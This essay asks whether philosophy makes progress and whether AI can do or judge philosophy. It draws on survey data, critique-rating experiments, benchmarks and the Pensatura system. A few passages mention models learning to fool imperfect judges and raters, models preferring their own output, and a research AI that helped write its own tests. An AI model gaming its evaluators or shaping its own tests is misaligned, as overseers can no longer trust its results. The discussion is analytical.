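Hiring more philosophers would do little for AI companies if philosophers never settle anything. The physicists Stephen Hawking and Leonard Mlodinow declared in *The Grand Design* (2010) that "philosophy is dead" because it had not kept up with science, particularly physics. Yet the same book defends "model-dependent realism", a disputed position in the philosophy of science which holds that people can ask whether a model of the world fits their observations, but not whether it matches a reality beyond all models.

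### Why philosophers agree so slowly

Chalmers made the charge more carefully in *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* (2015). He measures progress by whether the people who study a question come to agree on the truth, and argues that philosophers have not done so on most of the big questions. If half of them accept a view and half reject it, they can't have converged on the truth. Chalmers grants that philosophy has made other kinds of progress. But philosophers have agreed on far fewer answers than mathematicians and natural scientists, who have settled many of their big questions from a century ago.

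He thinks this is partly because an argument for a strong philosophical conclusion almost always has a premise that an opponent can reject without giving up much else. A new argument therefore tends to make the disagreement more sophisticated instead of ending it.

David Bourget and Chalmers measured the disagreement in the 2020 PhilPapers survey, which about 1,800 philosophers answered. The table shows the share who accepted or leaned towards each answer. Some chose more than one answer and others chose none.

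| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Which general theory of ethics is right? | Virtue ethics 37%, deontology (duties and rights) 32%, consequentialism (the best results) 31% |
| What is consciousness? | A matter of how a system works, whatever it is made of (functionalism) 33%; something non-physical (dualism) 22%; a state of the brain (identity theory) 13% |
| Will some future AI systems be conscious? | Yes 39%, no 27% |
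| Would you survive if a digital copy replaced your brain? | Yes 28%, no 54% |
| How many boxes should you take in Newcomb's problem? | Both 39%, one 31% |

Dai imagined an AI that offers to save people from death by moving their minds into a computer. Most of these philosophers think that anyone who accepted would die, but more than a quarter disagree.

Newcomb's problem is a puzzle in decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally. A reliable predictor has put $1 million in a closed box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that you would also take an open box containing $1,000. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, people who take only the closed box get $990,000 on average, and people who take both get $11,000. But the closed box has already been filled or left empty when you choose, so taking both gets you $1,000 more either way.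 Humans don't face this choice in real life, but an AI system could face something like it, because a company can run a copy of the system first and see what it does.

Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969. Among philosophers who picked an answer, about 60% chose to take both boxes in Bourget and Chalmers's first survey, in 2009, and 56% did in 2020. The surveys reached somewhat different groups, so the drop may not reflect a change in opinion, but it is certainly not a sign that philosophers are converging on an answer.

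The respondents agreed more about some practical questions than about the theories meant to answer them. Three-quarters opposed capital punishment and 89% thought cats are conscious, though they divided almost evenly on whether people may eat meat in ordinary circumstances. This agreement is encouraging for anyone who needs advice about a decision rather than a complete theory. But it is weaker evidence of progress than it looks, since academics may oppose capital punishment because of their politics rather than any argument.

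### Progress without agreement

Philosophers can discover that an argument fails without discovering whether its conclusion is true, and this can be very useful. Yudkowsky stopped urging people to build superintelligence as fast as possible after he found a bad assumption in his own reasoning, without first having to find out the meaning of life.

Philosophers have also helped to start or redirect sciences. The philosopher of biology Lucie Laplane and eight colleagues, including the physicist Carlo Rovelli, gave several examples in *Why science needs philosophy* (2019). One is Laplane's work on cancer stem cells. Some cancers seem to grow from a small number of these cells, and doctors hope to cure them by killing those cells. Laplane asked what kind of property being a stem cell is. If it belongs to a cell permanently, killing every cancer stem cell could be enough. If a cell can acquire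 it from its surroundings, ordinary cancer cells may turn into stem cells after the treatment, so doctors also have to treat the surroundings. Biologists can test which is true of a particular cancer, but they first had to distinguish the two possibilities.

A defender of Chalmers can reply that these successes were about narrower questions and that the big ones remain open. The successes also took time. In 1978 philosophers including Daniel Dennett pointed out that an animal shows it understands another's beliefs only if it can predict what the other will do when those beliefs are false. Psychologists published a test of this on children in 1983. Five years was quick for philosophy but is slow compared with AI, since ChatGPT did not exist five years ago.

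Lewis Ross sees another obstacle. According to LSE's *Are Philosophers Absurd?* (2026), he compares philosophy to a mature science, in which specialists break big questions into small ones and publish thousands of papers on them. Scientists then rely on each other's results, but philosophers are notoriously reluctant to defer to one another, so it is less clear what their specialized work achieves as a whole. They may be even more reluctant to defer to a machine.

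### Deciding before the experts agree

People who must act before philosophers agree can still take the disagreement into account. A common proposal is to give each moral view a probability and choose the action with the best expected value.

Suppose a company wants to know how a new model behaves under threat. It can simulate frightening threats or pay for a gentler test that reveals almost as much. If the model has no moral status, the gentler test is worse by 1 point because of the extra cost. If the model does have moral status, the gentler test is better by 50 points. Ana thinks the chance of moral status is 5%, so for her the gentler test is worth 0.05 × 50 − 0.95 × 1, or about 1.6 points more. Ben thinks the chance is 60%, so for him it is worth 29.6 points more. Despite their disagreement, both should choose the gentler test, as should anyone who puts the chance above 2%.

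If the gentler test had a drawback of 20 points instead of 1, the chance would have to exceed 29%, and Ana and Ben would disagree again. If it might miss a dangerous flaw, and the drawback were 100 points, the chance would have to exceed 67%, and both would choose the harsher test. The company can therefore also use this calculation to see that the philosophical question is worth more work only in the 20-point case, where Ana and Ben disagree.

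The method has serious problems. The 50 points and the 1 point come from different moral views, and there is no agreed way to put them on one scale. A view that almost nobody believes can also dominate the result. If someone gives a 0.1% chance to a view that puts a billion points at stake, that view will outweigh everything else. Some philosophers therefore prefer an imaginary parliament, in which each view gets seats in proportion to its probability and bargains with the others. A view with one seat in a thousand can't take over the parliament, but it might get nothing, even on an issue where it is right and the stakes are enormous.

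So philosophers also disagree about how to act on their disagreements. But a company can decide sensibly in cases like the first one long before anyone answers the underlying question, which makes the deadline easier to meet.

### Why mathematics was easier

Machines might do better than people. They have just transformed mathematics, a neighbouring subject. *Those OpenAI Math Results* (Weinberg, 2026) recounts that on October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts containing 337 results on open problems. The average result took about three hours of computing. In early December, *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, on the forum LessWrong, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the previous six months, more than were resolved between 1992 and 2025.

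Mathematicians can train machines this way because they can check a proof without already knowing the answer. If a model attempts a theorem a thousand times and succeeds once, a program such as Lean can find the one valid proof. Developers then reward the model for that attempt, and it improves.

Suppose a model writes a thousand philosophical arguments and only one is sound. A good judge approves 95% of sound arguments and 5% of unsound ones, so it will probably approve the sound one along with about 50 others. Fewer than 2% of the approved arguments will be sound, and rewarding them all would mostly teach the model which mistakes get past the judge. If half of the model's arguments were already sound, 95% of the approved ones would be too. An imperfect judge is therefore much more useful for improving a model that is already good at philosophy than for making a model good at it in the first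 place.

In the experiment on Gemma, De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues tried to get a training signal from the model itself. For each dilemma, they had it compare all 28 pairs of its eight answers in both orders, and counted a pair as a tie if the verdict flipped. This was a sensible way to stop the model from favouring whichever answer came first. But the same model wrote and judged the answers, so training changed how it did both, and nothing outside the model could correct it when it rated a bad argument highly.

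The OpenAI results point to another difference between mathematics and philosophy. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz found them "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help", although she thought people had a lot to learn from them. Mathematicians can believe a theorem because its proof has been checked, even if nobody understands the proof. If a machine produced an argument that fish have the same moral status as people, and nobody could follow it, hardly anyone would have grounds to believe the conclusion.

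The philosopher Justin Weinberg, who edits the news site Daily Nous, nevertheless thinks AI will affect some of philosophy as it affects mathematics. Philosophers often ask whether an argument is valid, whether a principle is compatible with a judgement, or what follows from a belief. Such questions have answers, and Weinberg expects future AI to find many of them.

### Grading arguments instead of conclusions

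Cooper and colleagues tried to build a better judge. They thought people who can't agree on whether utilitarianism is true might still agree on whether a particular objection to it is good, especially if they can see exactly what it is an objection to. They collected 442 short texts that defend a position, on subjects such as ethics, decision theory, consciousness, politics and AI safety, and 951 critiques of those texts. Language models wrote about half of the critiques. Six people produced 1,458 ratings, though Emery Cooper rated all but five of the critiques.

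Raters scored each critique from 0 to 1 on seven scales:

- Centrality: how much it would hurt the position if the claims under attack were false
- Strength: how far the critique refutes those claims
- Correctness: how much of what it says is true
- Clarity: whether a careful reader can tell what it means
- Dead weight: how much of it is beside the point
- Single issue: whether it sticks to one objection
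- Overall quality

The overall score starts as centrality multiplied by strength. For example, a critique that half refutes a claim that half the position depends on starts at 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25, because it refutes about a quarter of the position.

One of the texts claims to derive an "ought" from an "is", which Hume thought nobody could do. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
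2. All of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

According to the first critique, premise 1 already contains an "ought". But premise 1 only reports what Aunt Dahlia thinks, just as a report that she believes the moon is made of cheese would not be a claim about the moon. Three raters gave the critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05, while Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9 and praised its insight. Another critique correctly places the trick in premise 2. The premise that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true implies that people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do. The raters gave this critique 0.95, 1 and 1.

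Cooper and colleagues call Claude's mistake fairly typical, because Claude reached the wrong conclusion without much thought. Showing models examples first made them reason more thoroughly and avoid some of these failures.

They then tested how well models ranked critiques of the same position. If Emery Cooper gave two critiques 0.9 and 0.2, a model that ranked them the wrong way round lost 0.7 points, and one that rated them equal lost half as much. Average losses for some of the models were:

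| Judge | Average loss |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.080 |
| o3-pro | 0.083 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.099 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.115 |
| GPT-4o | 0.146 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.158 |
| Random ratings | 0.173 |

The margins of error are about 0.02, so the ranking of the top models is uncertain. But models that were better at other things were generally also better at judging philosophical arguments, and the best had less than half the loss of random guessing.

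Extra reasoning helped much less than one might expect. Cooper and colleagues tested "thinking", the long private reasoning that had greatly improved AI in mathematics, by comparing ten pairs of models, or of settings of the same model, with and without it. With thinking, the loss fell in six pairs, rose in three and stayed the same in one, and most of the changes were small. The researchers guess that companies had trained this reasoning mainly on mathematics and code, where they could check the answers, and that it did not carry over to this task.

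In *ArgBench* (2026), which combines 46 older tests of skill with arguments, judging the quality of an argument was the hardest skill for the models, and asking them to reason step by step worked best for it. This is probably compatible with Cooper and colleagues' result, though it seems to contradict it. Claude Opus 4 had already reasoned step by step about Aunt Dahlia in its visible answer, so Cooper and colleagues were testing whether further reasoning would help.

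People were still ahead of the models. On a second measure, which compares the ratings on nearly every scale, Caspar Oesterheld's ratings differed from Emery Cooper's by 0.139 on average, while GPT-5's differed by 0.208 on the same critiques. But the models all date from 2025 or earlier, which is a long time ago in AI, and Cooper and colleagues already thought the best of them were getting close to experts.

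The human ratings are the most interesting part for the dispute about progress. After discussing 52 of the critiques for seven or eight hours, the raters agreed closely on nearly all of them, including one whose conclusion some thought right and others thought wrong. Three large disagreements remained. One was about a critique that compares a person born without legs to a person whose government removed their legs at birth, and argues that the two are equally unfree. The raters' overall scores for it ranged from 0.35 to 0.78, because some found the comparison much more convincing than others did.

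This supports the claim that philosophers can agree about arguments without agreeing about conclusions, but only modestly, because the raters were a few people with similar interests using a rubric that some of them had written. The dataset is also a flawed test of machines. Most of the model-written critiques were weak, and the researchers' long critiques were nearly always strong, so a judge could score well by recognizing the style.

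### Newer tests

Anthropic has since built a Conceptual Reasoning Index and used it to compare several companies' best models as of August 10, 2026. The index includes 407 multiple-choice questions, most of them by Oesterheld, about situations like Newcomb's problem in which an AI deals with copies or accurate predictions of itself. Anthropic leaves another 130 questions out of the score because they measure a model's attitudes to decision theory, not its ability to reason about it. Scoring only reasoning is a good way to test a subject on which experts disagree, but a model could get full marks without helping anyone decide whether to take one box or both in Newcomb's problem.

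*How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) uses a similar approach. A law professor wrote fourteen questions about the legal philosophy in judges' opinions, and three people with training in the subject each answered all of them for 220 American opinions. Researchers can compare a model's answers with these 9,240 human answers. The answers are about which view of the law a judge relied on, so they don't settle which view is right.

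Other researchers have tested whether AI can do philosophy, not just judge it. *The Counterexample Game* (2026) had models analyse a concept, look for counterexamples and repair the analysis, in repeated rounds. For instance, a model might define a gift as something a person hands over without payment. A wallet handed to a robber is a counterexample, so the model adds that the giver must be willing. A borrowed book that someone willingly returns is a counterexample to the new definition. People and models largely agreed on which counterexamples were good. But more rounds made the analyses longer without necessarily making them better.

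Philosophers find AI's work harder to dismiss than they admit. Yibo Meng and three colleagues followed 16 philosophers for three years, interviewed them and asked them to rate anonymous answers to philosophical questions. Over that time, the philosophers became more familiar with AI and more impressed by its formal competence, but in interviews they consistently denied that it was really doing philosophy. In the blind ratings, they credited it with kinds of originality that people usually associate with human philosophers. Meng and colleagues call this a "failure of expectation calibration". Weinberg's *A Failure of Expectation Calibration* (2026) suggests that the philosophers may have been moving the goalposts, coming to understand better what they valued in philosophy, or perhaps doing a little of both. Sixteen people are too few to show how common this is, and the ratings for originality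 don't show that the AI's answers were right.

An earlier experiment had a similar result. Eric Schwitzgebel and two colleagues trained GPT-3 on Dennett's writings and asked experts to pick Dennett's real answer out of five. The experts were right about half the time, well above the 20% they would have got by guessing. But *From Text to Discovery* (2026) notes that they did worse than the researchers had expected.

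More evidence is coming from a study of AI's philosophical skills, which Daily Nous reported on September 25, and from a contest for essays by AI. Weinberg's *Coordinating the Philosophy Profession's Response to the Use of AI in Research* (2026) mentions both. Elliott Thornley and Zachary Goodsell of the National University of Singapore organized the contest, the AI Philosophy Competition. Its judges, who include Chalmers and other well-known philosophers, will announce the results at the end of January 2027. Every entry needs a human custodian. Weinberg's *A Request from an AI* (2026) reports that this rule led an AI agent called Clips to write to Daily Nous on October 1.

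A brilliant winning essay would show that AI can produce good philosophy, but not that it can do so reliably. Entrants may guide their systems to some extent, and someone who generates two hundred essays and submits the best supplies much of the judgement. Entrants' reports on their methods will be worth reading along with the essays.

Current models seem weakest at judgement. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of its staff on any task. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. Epoch did not test philosophy, but these habits would be at least as damaging there, because no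 program can check whether a model's first attempt is wrong.

### Philosophy on an industrial scale

In *AI for Philosophy* (2026), David Strohmaier, a philosopher and computer scientist at Cambridge, expects AI to drive much of philosophy. He admits that there is no well-documented case of an AI solving a philosophical problem, and that AI's prose is often atrocious. He thinks scale will make up for this, because a question in metaphysics may depend on theories of meaning, knowledge and physics, and no person can read everything relevant. AI systems could translate thousands of published theories into formal logic and search them for contradictions and counterexamples. Strohmaier is most hopeful about fields such as decision theory, where a program can check some of the work. In other fields, he expects AI to map which combinations of views a reasonable person could hold. AI Impacts' *The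 purpose of philosophical AI will be* makes the similar but more modest prediction that AI's most likely role in the short term is to organize what philosophers have already written.

Strohmaier's argument is strong for contradictions, which a machine can find and people can then confirm. He also argues that spending more on computing will bring better results, because there are always more counterexamples to consider. This part is weaker, since more rounds of the counterexample game mostly made definitions longer.

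Graham Clay and Caleb Ontiveros are already building something like what Strohmaier describes. Their system, Pensatura, gives separate tasks to AI agents that look up sources, develop arguments and raise objections. It keeps the results so that later work can use or challenge them. Each argument includes its premises and an explanation of how they support the conclusion, so that an objector can attack either. In one of Clay's examples, a laboratory has an AI system that does research and had a hand in writing its own tests, and the laboratory must settle how much authority the system should have. How much the laboratory should trust a good result depends on how the system influenced the tests, and then on further arguments about risk and responsibility.

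Pensatura translates arguments into formal logic and checks them with Lean. This will catch some mistakes, but Lean would accept Aunt Dahlia's argument because it is valid. A philosopher is needed to notice the hidden moral claim in her second premise, since a proof checker won't detect it unless somebody has first specified which statements count as moral.

The system was using about 2 billion tokens a day in early November, and Clay expects hundreds of billions by the end of March 2027. If a token is three-quarters of a word, about 12,500 people would have to read for eight hours a day to keep up with 2 billion. Nobody needs to read every step, but people who rely on the conclusions will have to trust the system to choose what to show them. Clay has an interest in the project's success and is looking for funding. He also acknowledges that nobody yet knows what would count as success, and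 asks philosophers to help work it out.

### Doubts about philosophy by machine

Weinberg calls Pensatura a "fascinating" prospect if it comes close to working, but he is uneasy about the drive for efficiency behind it and about treating philosophy as a supply of answers. Seth Lazar likewise thinks philosophical progress is more than an accumulation of true claims. Readers of Leiter Reports' *Some skepticism about AI enthusiasm among philosophers* (2026) debated whether AI can contribute to the Socratic side of philosophy, which means thinking for oneself and questioning received wisdom.

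These are good reasons for people to keep doing philosophy. They matter less to an official who has to decide within days which AI systems the law should protect, and who would welcome a correct answer from any source. But the official also has to defend the decision to the public, and saying that a machine worked it out is a poor defence.

Schwitzgebel's doubt is more practical. In Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy*, he argues that readers have too little time to check every argument, so they need evidence about which ones deserve attention. Knowing that an expert wrote a text gives them some. Schwitzgebel says human experts think "differently and better" than language models, and that agreeing with a machine's draft as one reads it is not the same as finding the words oneself.

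One reader replied that a good journal's decision to publish a paper is such strong evidence of its quality that it hardly matters who wrote it. Another answered that even top journals vary a lot in quality. A third said that when a passage by a human philosopher was hard to follow, they used to assume that it made sense and keep trying. With a passage by Claude, they no longer knew whether the effort would be worthwhile.

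Schwitzgebel's claim that experts think better is probably true for now, but it could soon become false, and his argument would then favour machines. The argument also depends on readers knowing who wrote what. Noichl (2026), in *Around 12% of philosophy published today might be AI-generated*, ran a detector over nearly 12,000 papers from 2021 to 2026 and found that the share of text it flagged had risen to about 12%. Detectors make mistakes, but many readers are probably relying on a signal of authorship that has already become unreliable.

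AI could also produce agreement too easily. Pulse Augur's *AI models show artificial consensus, collapsing philosophical heterogeneity* summarizes a 2026 paper by Yuanming Shi and Andreas Haupt, who used models as stand-ins for philosophers and found that much of the real disagreement disappeared. Northeastern University's *What Philosophical Views do AIs Take?* describes how David Freeborn gave various models the PhilPapers survey. By Chalmers's measure, a profession that consulted such models might seem to make rapid progress. But if the models learned from much the same text, their agreement is weaker evidence than the same agreement among people who reached their views independently.

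### The price of a training signal

Philosophy has no proof checker, but companies could pay people who can judge arguments. Cooper and colleagues took about ten minutes for each rating of a short critique. At that rate, their 1,458 ratings would be about six weeks' work for one person. A million ratings would take 83 people one year, and 83 is fewer than one in twenty of those who answered the PhilPapers survey. If each person cost $100,000, the total would be $8.3 million, which is very little for a company that spends billions on computing.

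Adding more raters would reduce random errors but not the errors raters share. Most philosophers who answered the survey work in the English-speaking world and in one broad tradition, and a model that learned from their ratings would probably miss what that tradition misses. Companies would also have to keep collecting ratings, since a model in training would keep finding new ways to impress the raters.

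Forethought suggests an "escalating ladder", in which philosophers evaluate AI systems until some systems are better at philosophy than any person, and those systems then help with the next step. This can work only if people can recognize better philosophy than they can write, which they often can. For example, many readers who would not have spotted the trick in Aunt Dahlia's second premise can see it once somebody points it out. But in the case of the missing legs, the raters still disagreed after hours of discussion, and a machine would have learned whichever intuition its teachers happened to have. Even a machine that surpassed every human philosopher might not act on its conclusions, which is why Carlsmith separates the capability from the disposition to use it.

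The laboratory in Clay's example will probably have to decide before anyone has built such a ladder. It could already use AI to list the premises its decision depends on, look for hidden ones, and calculate how much the answer changes if a premise is 30% likely instead of 70%. If the answer stays the same, the laboratory can act. Otherwise, somebody has to judge how likely the premise is, and it should not be the research system whose authority is in question.
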